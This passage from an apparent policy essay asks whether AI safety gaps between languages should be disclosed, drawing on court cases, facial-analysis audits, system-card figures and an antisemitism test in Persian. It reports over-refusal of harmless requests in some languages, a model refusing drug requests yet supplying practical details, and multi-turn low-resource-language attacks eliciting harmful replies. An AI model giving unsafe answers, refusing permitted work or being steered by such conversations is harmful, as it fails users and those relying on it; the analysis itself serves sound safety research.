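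The court's other reason, that legislatures rather than judges should choose the languages, applies better to chatbots. The court observed that California's legislature had often done so. Some statutes require a translation once a language's speakers reach a set share of the people affected, between 1% and 10% in the court's examples. Others require a business that negotiates or advertises in a language to provide its contract or disclosures in that language. For chatbots, the second kind of rule seems better, because a population threshold would exclude many low-resource languages, whereas a developer chooses which languages to advertise in.

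The decision also covers only nonprescription drugs, and it leaves open whether a company is liable for misleading advertising in a foreign language. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that an advertisement is misleading if it praises a drug in one language and the company makes no reasonable effort to warn readers of that language about the risks. The aspirin was equally dangerous for all children, but with a language safety gap, X speakers may get both a worse product and a warning they can't read.

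### Claims of equal safety

A developer can also mislead X speakers by citing an overall result, without addressing them in particular. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* reports that model providers routinely cite multilingual evaluations as evidence that their models are safe for people who don't speak English. The 2026 study audits about twenty safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and finds that claims about the coverage of a whole collection often don't hold for individual languages. A developer could therefore report a high average in good faith and still leave X speakers with a false belief about the model's safety in X.

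The same can happen when a developer announces a fix. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises an experiment in eight languages in which researchers edited facts stored in a model. Corrections made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. The paper warns that safety patches could also be "English-only upgrades". This is an extrapolation, since the experiment tested edits to facts, not refusals, but it is a good reason to retest a fix in X before telling X speakers that the problem is solved.

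Some of these speakers also pay more for the less safe product. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that users of non-Latin scripts could face costs up to 5.6 times higher for an equivalent exchange, because developers charge by the unit of text and models split these scripts into more units.

Equal treatment is a weaker argument for disclosure than it seems, because it mainly requires the provider to fix or replace the less safe service. If a hospital puts up a sign in language X saying that its chatbot is less safe in X, it stops misleading patients but still treats them unequally. Equal treatment also requires disclosure when someone has claimed, or let people assume, that the service is equally safe.

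The three grounds protect different users to different degrees:

| Ground | Paying customers | Free users | People served through another company's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own decisions | Covered | Covered | Covered, though they may not know which model they are using |
| Honest selling | Covered most clearly | Less clearly covered, since they buy nothing | Covered mainly against the company they deal with |
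| Equal treatment | Covered if the developer implies equal safety | The same | Covered most strongly when the provider is a public service |

A developer often has no way to warn people who use its model through another company's product. But it can tell the company about the gap, and the company can then choose another model for language X, hand risky conversations to a person, or warn its users. If the developer conceals the gap, it deprives the company of these options.

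### Whether speakers can use what they learn

Knowing about a gap would let some speakers choose differently, but not others. A bilingual speaker can switch to English for a sensitive question. Someone who speaks only X can't, but she could try another chatbot, ask a nurse, or double-check anything the model tells her about doses. To do so, she needs to know which model has the problem and what kind of harm is involved. A notice that reports only a gap "in some languages" would give her nothing to act on.

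She may also keep using the chatbot because she has no better option. Under *Canterbury v. Spence*, a patient can't recover damages if a prudent person would have accepted the treatment even after hearing about the risk. That rule is sensible for compensation but too strict for deciding whether to warn, since a warned user can keep using the chatbot and still stop trusting it on one subject.

A bigger problem is that people ignore warnings. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) surveys research on loan terms, informed consent, contract small print and other legally required disclosures, and concludes that they generally fail. It argues that disclosure works only if a long series of unlikely steps all succeed. Lawmakers have to identify the right information, companies have to assemble and present it properly, and recipients have to read it, understand it and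 apply it to an unfamiliar decision, while many other disclosures compete for their attention. It also argues that required disclosure drives out better regulation. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) says more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

This objection is serious when applied to a law that would make every chatbot display a standard paragraph about language, but much weaker when applied to publishing a gap. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize only standard information that a law forces one party to give another, and they deny claiming that information never helps. A researcher's report can help speakers of the affected language who never see it, if a clinic reads it and switches models.

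The history of children's aspirin supports this distinction. A footnote in *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* records that reported cases of Reye's syndrome began to fall after 1982, apparently because children and teenagers were taking less aspirin. The federal labelling rule followed in 1986. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported the manufacturer's account that sales plummeted once the risk became widely known. Many families therefore acted on the information, apparently before the law required it on the label. The same article quotes the campaigner Sidney Wolfe, who feared that children of Spanish-speaking parents were still at risk seven years after the rule. Wolfe was making a charge rather than reporting a measurement, but the mother in the court case is one example of a parent who had not heard the news.

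Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil offer a more hopeful account in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works when the information becomes part of routines people already follow, and when the discloser notices and responds to people's choices. One of their main examples is the hygiene grade that Los Angeles restaurants display at the entrance, where customers see it while deciding whether to eat there.

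By this standard, a table in an English system card is nearly useless to an ordinary X speaker. A short message in X that appears when she mentions self-harm is more likely to help. It could tell her that the assistant makes more mistakes on this subject in X and give the number of a helpline whose staff speak X. It doesn't need to include the rates of unsafe answers, which would mean little to her at that moment. The court in *Montgomery* similarly said that doctors don't fulfil their duty by bombarding a patient with technical information she can't reasonably grasp.

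Many speakers will get the information from someone else, such as a relative, a community radio station or an interpreter. In the aspirin case, other members of the household could have translated the label, but the mother didn't ask them. A person who can't read a warning may not realise that it is worth translating, so translators and community organisations should hear about a gap directly.

### Fixing the model instead of warning about it

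If X speakers are at risk, perhaps the developer should remove the risk rather than tell them about it. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, makes this argument about software that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment. If such a system is unreliable or biased, he argues, doctors should give it a very narrow role or not use it until someone has established that it is reliable. Asking patients to accept the risk makes them responsible for something they can't reduce but hospitals, regulators and developers could. He also fears that disclosure could let these institutions answer a complaint by pointing out that the patient had been warned.

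This danger also applies to chatbots. A developer could add "may be less safe in X" to its terms of use and treat the problem as settled. That would be cheaper than recruiting testers who speak X, and the notice might stay there for years.

But Hatherley's conclusion depends partly on his setting. He discusses systems that advise a clinician, who can notice a bad recommendation and overrule it. An X speaker using a chatbot has no clinician to do this. He also asks only whether doctors who stay silent do something wrong, not whether disclosure would be wise. His remedies include documents that describe a system's strengths and limitations to clinicians. He therefore accepts disclosure to people who can act on it, and for many chatbots that person is the user.

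Another of Hatherley's arguments is harder to answer. Nobody requires doctors to tell patients about their own biases, so he considers it inconsistent to require disclosure of bias in software. An X speaker who gives up a chatbot may likewise end up with a human service that treats X speakers badly. That is a good reason to compare the chatbot with her actual alternatives rather than an ideal doctor. It doesn't justify hiding a measured gap, because a patient can at least form an impression of her doctor over time, while a chatbot user can't see how often other people receive dangerous replies.

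A developer can fix a safety gap and also warn the speakers it affects. If the fix takes a week, a separate public warning may achieve little. But if the fix has to wait for a new model, those speakers bear the risk for months, and the developer owes them a warning in the meantime. The warning should name the model version and stay in place until a retest in the affected language shows that the fix worked.

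Some gaps may be fairly easy to fix. Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that adjusts about 3% of a model's parameters, chosen separately for each language, and report better safety in all ten languages tested with little loss of general ability. They tested open models, so the result may not transfer to the leading commercial ones. If it does, developers would have less excuse for warning users about a gap instead of fixing it. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) similarly urge policymakers to work out which problems need real regulation instead of another notice.

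### When publicity hurts the speakers

Publishing a gap could also make things worse for X speakers. The best-supported worry is that an embarrassed developer will make the model refuse far more in X. Stricter filters are quick to install, but they can flag many harmless messages, as shown in tests by Sabadin and colleagues, who all have ties to a company that sells moderation software. One small open filter sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe. When the researchers counted only "unsafe" messages as flagged, it flagged 40% to 50% of harmless messages in ten of the eleven languages. When they counted "controversial" messages too, the range rose to 78% to 85%. The messages were designed to resemble hate speech, so the rates for everyday conversation should be lower, but the stricter setting would still flag more.

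A filter that flags many messages doesn't necessarily protect people either. Another filter flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic messages, more than in any other language, and still missed 15.9% of subtle hate. That was almost three times its miss rate in any other language except Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that raising a filter's sensitivity without enough data in the language silences more of its speakers. The evidence for this trade-off comes from tests of moderation filters. It is plausible that publicity has led a chatbot developer to make the same trade-off, but that remains a conjecture.

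A developer might also drop X. If few X speakers pay, withdrawing the language could cost less than repairing it. The aspirin manufacturer stopped making its children's product in December 1986, after sales fell. That withdrawal probably helped children, because parents could buy them other pain relievers. X speakers might have no substitute that works in their language, or only one with weaker safeguards. It is speculative to apply the aspirin case to a language, but the incentive to withdraw is clear enough that a researcher should ask the developer about its plans for X before publishing.

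Stigma is harder to assess. A headline about "the most dangerous language for AI" could give readers a low opinion of the people who speak it. The ranking behind such a headline may even be due to chance. When Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten equally well-served languages with 100 test cases each, the best and worst still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average.

Prejudice against ways of speaking affects safety systems. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which models trained on hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. But in the same study, people labelled fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect the writer was probably using. Information about a language can thus reduce prejudice as well as increase it. This isn't evidence about safety reports, but it suggests wording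 matters. The wording "Model M fails X speakers" correctly places the fault in the model rather than the language, unlike "X is unsafe".

The most serious risk is that companies or governments will watch people who write in X more closely. Lucas and colleagues count at least 22 countries that require automated content moderation, and warn that governments could exploit these systems for censorship. Sabadin and colleagues favour filters that judge a whole conversation, but acknowledge that these expose more private speech than filters that judge one message. If a report announces that criminals can get help in X, a hostile government could use that to justify inspecting everyone who writes in X. This last step is conjecture, but it would still deserve a lot of weight for a persecuted minority, because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse.

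Most of these dangers are greater with misuse gaps. Reporting that people can get harmful help in language X can encourage restrictions on X speakers or suspicion of them. If the report instead shows that a chatbot responds badly to X speakers in distress, it can encourage better responses, although the developer could still stop supporting the language. When a protection gap is well measured, the tester is also weighing an existing risk against mostly conjectural ones. That favours carefully worded disclosure, unless there is specific evidence that it would harm speakers.

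### Who may speak for a language community

X speakers may disagree about this balance, so a researcher might want to ask "the community". *The Right to AI* (2025) supports doing so. It argues that communities should help design and govern AI, not just consume it, and should be able to set up consent-based arrangements for the use of data. Banerjee and colleagues similarly want local communities to define what counts as harm.

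The best-known statement of a collective claim over data is the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance released in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote the principles partly in response to the open-data movement, which it criticised for promoting data sharing while neglecting power differences and the history of how outsiders have used information about Indigenous peoples. Under the second principle, Indigenous peoples have authority over data about them, including how others collect and use it.

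These principles apply more to some parts of a safety test than to others. Recordings, stories or test questions that an Indigenous community supplied are clearly its data, and it has strong authority over whether anyone publishes them. A model's failure rate in the language is mainly a fact about a company's product. The community has an interest in that figure because publishing it could affect every speaker, but each person who uses the model has an interest in it too. Letting a community suppress the figure would also protect the company from criticism.

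It also matters whether anyone can speak for the people who use the language. A small Indigenous nation may have an elected council with a recognised role in cultural matters. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in several countries, and no organisation represents them all. A language academy, a diaspora group and a national government might each claim to represent them, and the government could be the one a minority fears most. For a language like this, a researcher can consult widely but can't obtain the community's consent.

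Suppose a recognised council asks a researcher not to publish a protection gap because it fears that the developer will withdraw support for the language, while some speakers who use the chatbot for health questions want to know about it. Medical law allows a patient to refuse information, but only for herself. It also lets a doctor withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health, but both courts kept this exception narrow so that doctors couldn't use it to steer a patient's choice. A council that withholds a warning from adults for their own good makes a similar decision for many people, most of whom haven't asked it to.

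The comparison isn't perfect, because a doctor can tell one patient without telling the next, while a published report exposes every speaker to its consequences, including those who preferred silence. The council's objection should therefore weigh heavily in how the researcher discloses the gap. She could delay a paper that names the language, leave out the test items, or give the council time to negotiate with the developer. Meanwhile, she could inform the clinics that use the chatbot, or press the developer to add a warning to the product, so that the people at risk learn of the gap with less publicity. If those measures fail and speakers remain in danger, the council's objection alone shouldn't keep her silent.

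This changes if the researcher agreed to let the council control publication to get test questions or help from native speakers. She should then keep the agreement, both because she made it and because breaking it would make the next community less willing to take part. Researchers and communities should therefore settle before testing begins what will happen if the results reveal a danger to users, including whom the researcher may warn without further permission.

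## Whether publicity makes developers close gaps

A warning can help speakers even if the developer never fixes the model, but much of the case for publishing depends on the stronger claim that publicity makes developers close gaps sooner.

A developer that knows about a gap in language X can fix it, which may mean paying native speakers, collecting data and retraining the model. It can also ignore the gap, which does the developer little harm as long as outsiders don't know. Publication makes ignoring the gap riskier, because customers may switch and journalists and regulators may start asking questions. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* adds that if people can compare models in their own language, developers will compete to improve their models in the languages they have neglected.

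The competition argument is weakest for the languages with the largest gaps. By the same paper's figures, the EU's low-resource official languages are the mother tongues of about 2.2 million people in the EU, or 0.5% of the speakers it counts. A developer could lose all of them as customers with little effect on its revenue. If publicity works for these languages, the pressure probably has to come from people who don't speak them, such as regulators, reporters or a large customer that serves the public.

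Publication can also work by alerting the developer to a gap it didn't know about, but a private email would do that too. The case for public disclosure therefore depends mostly on evidence that developers who already knew about a problem acted faster once it became public.

### The facial analysis audits

The best-known evidence comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They grouped the photographs by gender and skin type. All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, and none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru named the systems' makers as Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese firm behind Face++.

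Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They used the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Error rate for darker-skinned women | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in the first audit) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
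| Amazon (not in the first audit) | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not in the first audit) | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions by then, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. People usually cite this result to show that naming a company works.

The result is encouraging, but the comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers chose which companies to test first, and those companies may have differed from the other two, Amazon and Kairos, in budget, customers or plans already under way. Amazon and Kairos also have no earlier figures, so nobody can tell from these audits how much they had improved over the same period. With only five companies, chance is also a plausible explanation. If naming had no effect and the three named companies had been chosen at random, they would still have had the three lowest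 error rates one time in ten.

Still, general progress in the technology doesn't explain the results well. Amazon had plenty of money and engineers and could read *Gender Shades*, yet its system misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women. This suggests that publicizing a type of problem is less effective than naming the companies that have it. If the same is true of chatbots, studies are much less likely to lead to a fix when they don't name the model that did worse, as in the ten-language joint test of "Model A" and "Model B".

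The audits can't show whether the companies acted because of public pressure or because they learned of the errors, since the researchers sent all three companies their results before publishing them. They do show why someone other than the developer should check the repair. IBM tested its new version on its own, similar set of faces and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. Part of the difference may come from the confidence threshold IBM used for counting answers, but a customer who had read only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

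### Faster software patches

Research on software flaws comes closer to isolating the effect of pressure. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues studied how quickly vendors released patches for security flaws. Much of their data came from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of flaws and passes them to vendors. A vendor could therefore know about a flaw some time before the public did, which let the researchers compare how fast patches arrived before and after publication.

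They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, if it hadn't released one already. Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching an undisclosed flaw and a 2.5% chance of patching a disclosed one. These rates are invented, and only their ratio comes from the study. The vendor would take an average of 100 days to patch an undisclosed flaw and 40 days to patch a disclosed one. After 45 days, it would have patched about 36% of the undisclosed flaws and 68% of the disclosed ones.

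Disclosure was not randomly assigned here either. The researchers controlled for factors such as severity, but flaws that become public early may differ from those that stay secret in ways their data didn't capture. This evidence is still stronger than the facial analysis audits because it covers many flaws and vendors, and the result held in a second dataset.

They also found that vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed the flaw, so the discloser's reputation seems to matter. Vendors responded faster to more severe flaws. A developer might likewise respond faster to a government institute's report of dangerous advice about self-harm than to a blog post about rude replies.

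But it is risky to apply the figure of two and a half to language gaps. When a software flaw becomes public, criminals can use it against the vendor's customers, so the vendor has an urgent reason to fix it. Publishing a misuse gap creates a similar danger, though the victims may not be the developer's customers. Publishing a protection gap creates no new attackers, so the developer faces embarrassment and perhaps some lost sales, and may feel less urgency. A software vendor can usually patch an existing product, but some language gaps may have to wait for a new model, even if the developer wants to fix them sooner. If the developer has released the model's weights publicly, it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

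### Who gets credit for the progress since 2023

Some leading models no longer show the gaps that researchers found in 2023. The papers that exposed those gaps may not be the reason, because models have improved in almost every way since then, and general improvement shrinks a gap by itself. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of requests in English and 12% in another language, and better training halves both rates. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5 even though the developer did nothing for the second language in particular, and its speakers still get unsafe answers six times as often as English speakers.

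Comparing ratios avoids this problem. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives safety results for four models in seven languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and less capable model, had an unsafe rate of 2.9% in Korean and 1.4% in English. For Opus 4.6, the rates were 0.3% in Korean and 0.9% in English. The Korean rate therefore went from about twice the English rate to a third of it, whereas the same proportional improvement in both languages would have left the ratio unchanged. This still doesn't show what caused the change. A model that understands Korean better may recognise more harmful requests in Korean, and a company that wants Korean customers has its own reasons to improve safety in Korean.

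Anthropic itself published a gap in the same card, which reports that Opus 4.6 refused 1.1% of harmless requests in Arabic and Hindi, about three times its English rate. By September, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in the same seven languages when used without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. The gap closed after publication, but over-refusal had also fallen in English, and Anthropic had updated its tests in the meantime. Anthropic also found the problem itself, so it might have fixed it even without publishing it.

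Better evidence would come from comparing languages whose safety gaps researchers have publicised with similar languages whose gaps they haven't. Suppose languages X and Y have similar amounts of digital text, a model's unsafe rate was 12% in both in 2023, and a widely read paper then reported only the rate for X. If the rates are now 4% in X and 7% in Y, the 5-point fall in Y is a reasonable estimate of general progress, and publicity might explain the further 3-point fall in X. Researchers would need several pairs, since any single pair could differ for an unrelated reason. The comparison would also underestimate the effect of publicity if the paper led developers to improve safety in both languages.

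A basic version of this test would be inexpensive. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* reports fees of $134.54 for putting 200 requests in each of 24 languages to five models. However, that test relied on machine translation and an automated judge, and a careful one would have to pay native speakers. Publication may well have helped to narrow language gaps, but until someone runs the test, the size of its contribution is unknown.

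### What developers publish

Developers can publicize gaps themselves by reporting results in each language when they release a model, as Anthropic did in its card for Opus 4.6. The table's unsafe rates for Opus 4.6 are 100% minus the harmless-response rates in the card.

| Language | Unsafe, Sonnet 4.5 | Unsafe, Opus 4.6 | Over-refusal, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.40% | 0.89% | 0.37% |
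| Arabic | 1.81% | 0.13% | 1.09% |
| Chinese | 2.66% | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| French | 1.54% | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 2.91% | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Russian | 1.96% | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Hindi | 2.08% | 0.22% | 1.06% |

The newer model was a little less safe in English than in the other six languages, and in Arabic and Hindi the extra safety came with more needless refusals. Anthropic similarly suggested that the model balanced caution slightly differently in some languages. The card doesn't give margins of error for each language, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

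The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers the same seven languages and 16 kinds of harm but combines the results across languages. Anthropic reports that 94.67% of responses were harmless without a system prompt and 99.53% were harmless on claude.ai, its consumer site, where the model gets extra safety instructions. Both figures were measured without the additional safeguards the company applies in production.

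A pooled rate can hide a large gap. Suppose that each of the seven languages supplies an equal share of the requests, that six have a harmless rate of 96%, and that the seventh has a rate of 86.7%:

(6 × 96% + 86.7%) ÷ 7 ≈ 94.67%

In this invented case, speakers of the seventh language get unsafe answers 13.3% of the time and speakers of the other six get them 4% of the time, yet the average rate of safe answers matches the 94.67% on the card. Seven languages at 94.67% each would give the same average. Anthropic's published margin of error, 0.73 points either way, doesn't help a reader tell these cases apart, because it measures uncertainty about the average, not how much the languages differ.

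The pooled rate does set a limit on how bad the worst language could be. With equal shares, no language can have an unsafe rate higher than the pooled unsafe rate multiplied by the number of languages, because at that point all the other languages would have to be perfect:

| | Pooled unsafe rate | Highest possible rate in one of seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (average of the seven published rates) | 0.36% | 2.6% |
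| Fable 5.1 on claude.ai | 0.47% | 3.3% |
| Fable 5.1 without a system prompt | 5.33% | 37.3% |

Nothing suggests that any language is near 37%, but a breakdown by language is more useful when the average leaves room for a large gap. The average alone would have ruled out a large gap for Opus 4.6, but it rules out very little for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt. The card therefore stopped including the breakdown when readers had more use for it. Results without a system prompt also matter to many speakers, because other companies build products on the model and may not add safety instructions as good as Anthropic's.

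Anthropic might reasonably have dropped the table because it kept showing little difference between languages. The February card reported minimal differences, and *Section 8*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same for that model. Anthropic also explains why Fable 5.1 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5. Most of the difference came from requests about illegal drugs, where the model often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details, and the company says it grades such answers strictly. This makes a hidden language problem a less likely cause of the lower score. But readers know which subject lowered the score most because Anthropic looked at the subjects separately, and a breakdown by language could tell them as much about the languages.

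The seven languages in Anthropic's cards include none of the three low-resource languages that Deng and colleagues tested in 2023. Three years of published papers about low-resource languages have not led the company to report on these three in the cards, though it may test them privately.

Newer, harder tests may leave out languages other than English. By early 2026, Claude models were scoring close to 100% on the standard requests, so Anthropic built a more difficult set, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts for each of 14 subjects, but ran it only in English. The harder prompts changed some models' results considerably. Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused 0.04% of the standard harmless requests in English but 8.5% of the new ones. Readers of the card can't tell whether the same prompts would have caused more or fewer refusals in Hindi.

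OpenAI and Google have also published more about how capable their models are in each language than about how safe they are. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gives the model's score on a translated knowledge test in each of more than a dozen languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but breaks down its results on harmful requests by type of harm rather than by language. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, gives a single figure for the change in multilingual safety since the previous model. Both cards are more than a year old, and both companies have released newer models.

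Short public summaries contain even less. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarises its tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in plain English for people who won't read a full system card. The summaries cover honesty, political even-handedness, elections and hidden instructions in web pages, but they give no safety results by language. Anthropic also releases models quickly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) appeared on 9 November, barely ten weeks after the card for version 5.1, so even a perfect table of results by language would soon have described an older model.

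Comparing languages isn't technically hard for a large developer. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* describes a study in which Anthropic compared more than 300,000 anonymised conversations from May 2026 across the 20 languages most used on claude.ai. The study found, for example, that Claude was warmer and more polite in Arabic. It examined the values Claude expresses, and measuring unsafe answers takes more work because somebody has to judge them. But a company that can compare politeness in 20 languages could presumably publish seven unsafe rates it has already measured.

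### What "evaluated in many languages" can mean

Even a separate figure for each language is only as reliable as the test behind it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, the 2026 audit, examined 25 "slices", each consisting of one language within one resource. The audit checked the papers' claims against their methods sections and, where possible, against the downloadable files. It found that a dataset advertising 20,000 examples and 14 languages may have only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of those languages, checked by a single person.

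One resource allows a clean comparison of Hausa and Swahili because its makers put both through the same process, with a minimum score of 70 for translation quality. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones 66.4, but the makers still released the Hausa material in a collection covering ten African languages. Hausa conversations scored 93.3, so translation into Hausa wasn't generally poor. In another case, a paper described 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release contained 300.

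The gaps in subject matter are more worrying. The audit found no Hausa data labelled for self-harm, original or translated, and for Swahili it found only translated material that native speakers had adapted. A developer would need such data to check how a chatbot replies to a Hausa or Swahili speaker in distress. If a system card stated that a model had passed safety tests in Hausa, readers might easily assume that the tests covered self-harm. The authors acknowledge that they searched by following citations and probably missed some resources, and a developer may have private data. Still, a developer that says its model passed safety tests in Hausa should be able to say which subjects it tested.

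The audit recommends that a model card state, for each language it makes a claim about, how much data the test used, where the data came from and who checked it. This would make publicity more accurate. It would also make it more effective, because a developer faces little pressure over its model's performance in Hausa if a vague statement about 14 languages has convinced people that the model performs well enough in Hausa.

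### What the rules ask for

None of the main rules or commitments on AI transparency requires developers to publish safety results by language.

At India's AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, several AI companies voluntarily committed to strengthening evaluations across languages and cultural settings. The commitment encourages more testing, but a company can keep it without publishing a figure for any particular language, and nobody can fine a company for breaking it.

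California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Under the law, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report that lists the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but they don't have to say whether these risks are greater in some languages. Most protection gaps fall outside the requirement on catastrophic risks anyway, because bad advice to one person in distress doesn't count as a catastrophic risk under the law, however many times it happens.

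Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter assess "systemic" risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and report to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only as far as it is needed to assess or reduce those risks. A serious misuse gap could well belong in such an assessment, since the risk remains if a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but helps in X. However, the code doesn't require a separate result for each language, and the public might never see one. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both the California law and the EU code, but its card for Fable 5.1 still pools results across languages.

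In 2024, *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* went further, proposing that the AI Office require developers of the most powerful models to report how capable each model is in each of the EU's 24 official languages and how well it resists harmful requests in any human language. The paper advised against setting a minimum score at first, because there was no agreed test, but said that reporting could lead to stricter requirements later, as it says happened with EU rules on carbon emissions. It also argued that the rest of the world would benefit, because developers release much the same models everywhere.

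The proposal would test resistance to misuse beyond the 24 official languages, because an attacker can pick any language, but its capability reports would cover only those 24. That narrower scope makes less sense for protecting users, since an Arabic or Kurdish speaker living in Germany also needs a chatbot that responds well to distress. The paper does mention that the reports could later extend to other languages and dialects.

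### A gap that made the news

In July 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a language gap and named the companies involved. According to Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026), its researchers gave eight prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March, during the war with Iran, and collected 800 responses. All four chatbots rejected antisemitic ideas less effectively in Persian than in English.

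The chatbots' answers differed in content between English and Persian. When asked in English whether Iran spreads antisemitism, Gemini nearly always said it does, but it rarely said so in Persian. Several models treated a question containing a derogatory Persian word about Jews as ordinary political science. The answers also differed in quality. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English responses and none in Persian, and Gemini's Persian responses described the ongoing war as a hypothetical future conflict.

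The study is good evidence about those prompts but weaker evidence about Persian in general. It has 25 responses for each combination of chatbot and prompt, enough to show that a difference didn't come from one unusual conversation. But it used only eight prompts, which the ADL chose because they bear on antisemitism and the war. The article also doesn't identify the model versions. A developer could reasonably ask for more detail before accepting that its safeguards are generally worse in Persian, though it would have a harder time defending the answers about the war.

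If publicity can make developers act, this kind should, because the ADL is well known, it named all four products, its chief executive publicly called the findings "deeply troubling", and the subject was in the news. Israel National News quotes two ADL officials and nobody from the four companies, so its account doesn't show whether the companies accepted the findings or planned to act on them.

Anthropic's next major card doesn't settle the question either, because Persian isn't one of the seven languages in its test of harmful requests. The remaining option is for the ADL to run the same prompts on the current models, along with new, unpublished prompts on the same subjects. If the models improved only on the old prompts, the companies would have fixed the examples but not the underlying problem. Improvement on both sets would be good for Persian speakers, but to show that publicity caused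 it, the ADL would also have to test a similar language whose safety gaps it hadn't publicised.

### Cheaper ways to look safe

A developer under pressure wants the bad publicity to stop, and some ways of stopping it take much less work than closing the gap.

A developer can avoid bad publicity by testing fewer languages. Suppose one company tests 40 languages, finds gaps in five and reports them all, while a competitor tests seven and finds none. The headlines will be about the first company, although its users are probably better off. If developers expect to be punished for what they report, a rule that makes them publish every result gives them a reason to stop looking. A regulator or an outside tester should choose the languages instead, so that a developer can't benefit from testing fewer. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* goes partway towards this by fixing the list of languages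 for its reports on capability.

A developer can also raise a pooled score by choosing which languages to include. If it added three languages with a harmless rate of 98% to the seven that average 94.67%, the pooled rate would rise to about 95.7% without making the chatbot any safer. The test would also look more thorough because it covered more languages.

Dropping a language entirely is more drastic, and the same 2024 paper reported no known documented case of a developer doing so, though companies had restricted other features, such as image generation and singing. Facial analysis offers a partial precedent. In 2022, four years after *Gender Shades*, Microsoft announced that it would retire its feature that guesses gender. By then it had greatly reduced the errors, and it gave broader reasons, including privacy and the danger of stereotyping, so the audit doesn't fully explain the decision.

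A chatbot developer could withdraw more quietly, by removing X from its list of supported languages without changing the model. The model would still answer people who write in X, and its answers would be unsafe just as often, but the developer could reply to critics that it had never promised to support X. California's requirement to list supported languages might encourage this, because the law sets no safety standard for listed languages and doesn't require developers to warn people whose language isn't listed.

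The best-documented danger is that developers fix only what the published tests measure. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* cites a 2026 study that repeated an earlier kind of test on commercial models. Single translated requests, which had often drawn harmful responses in 2023, now mostly failed to do so. Longer conversations in the same low-resource languages still led to harmful responses between 42% and 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. The audit concludes that providers seem to have fixed the weakness that was easy to benchmark but left the one in longer conversations largely unfixed.

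That reading is plausible, but the audit gives two reasons for caution. First, it reports that the longer conversations work about as often in these languages as in English, so the remaining weakness may be general rather than a language safety gap. Second, the cause could run in either direction. Developers may have lacked the data to fix the problem, or they may have neglected the data because nobody had yet publicised the problem. The latter possibility would support publication, since it implies that developers respond to what becomes public and ignore the rest.

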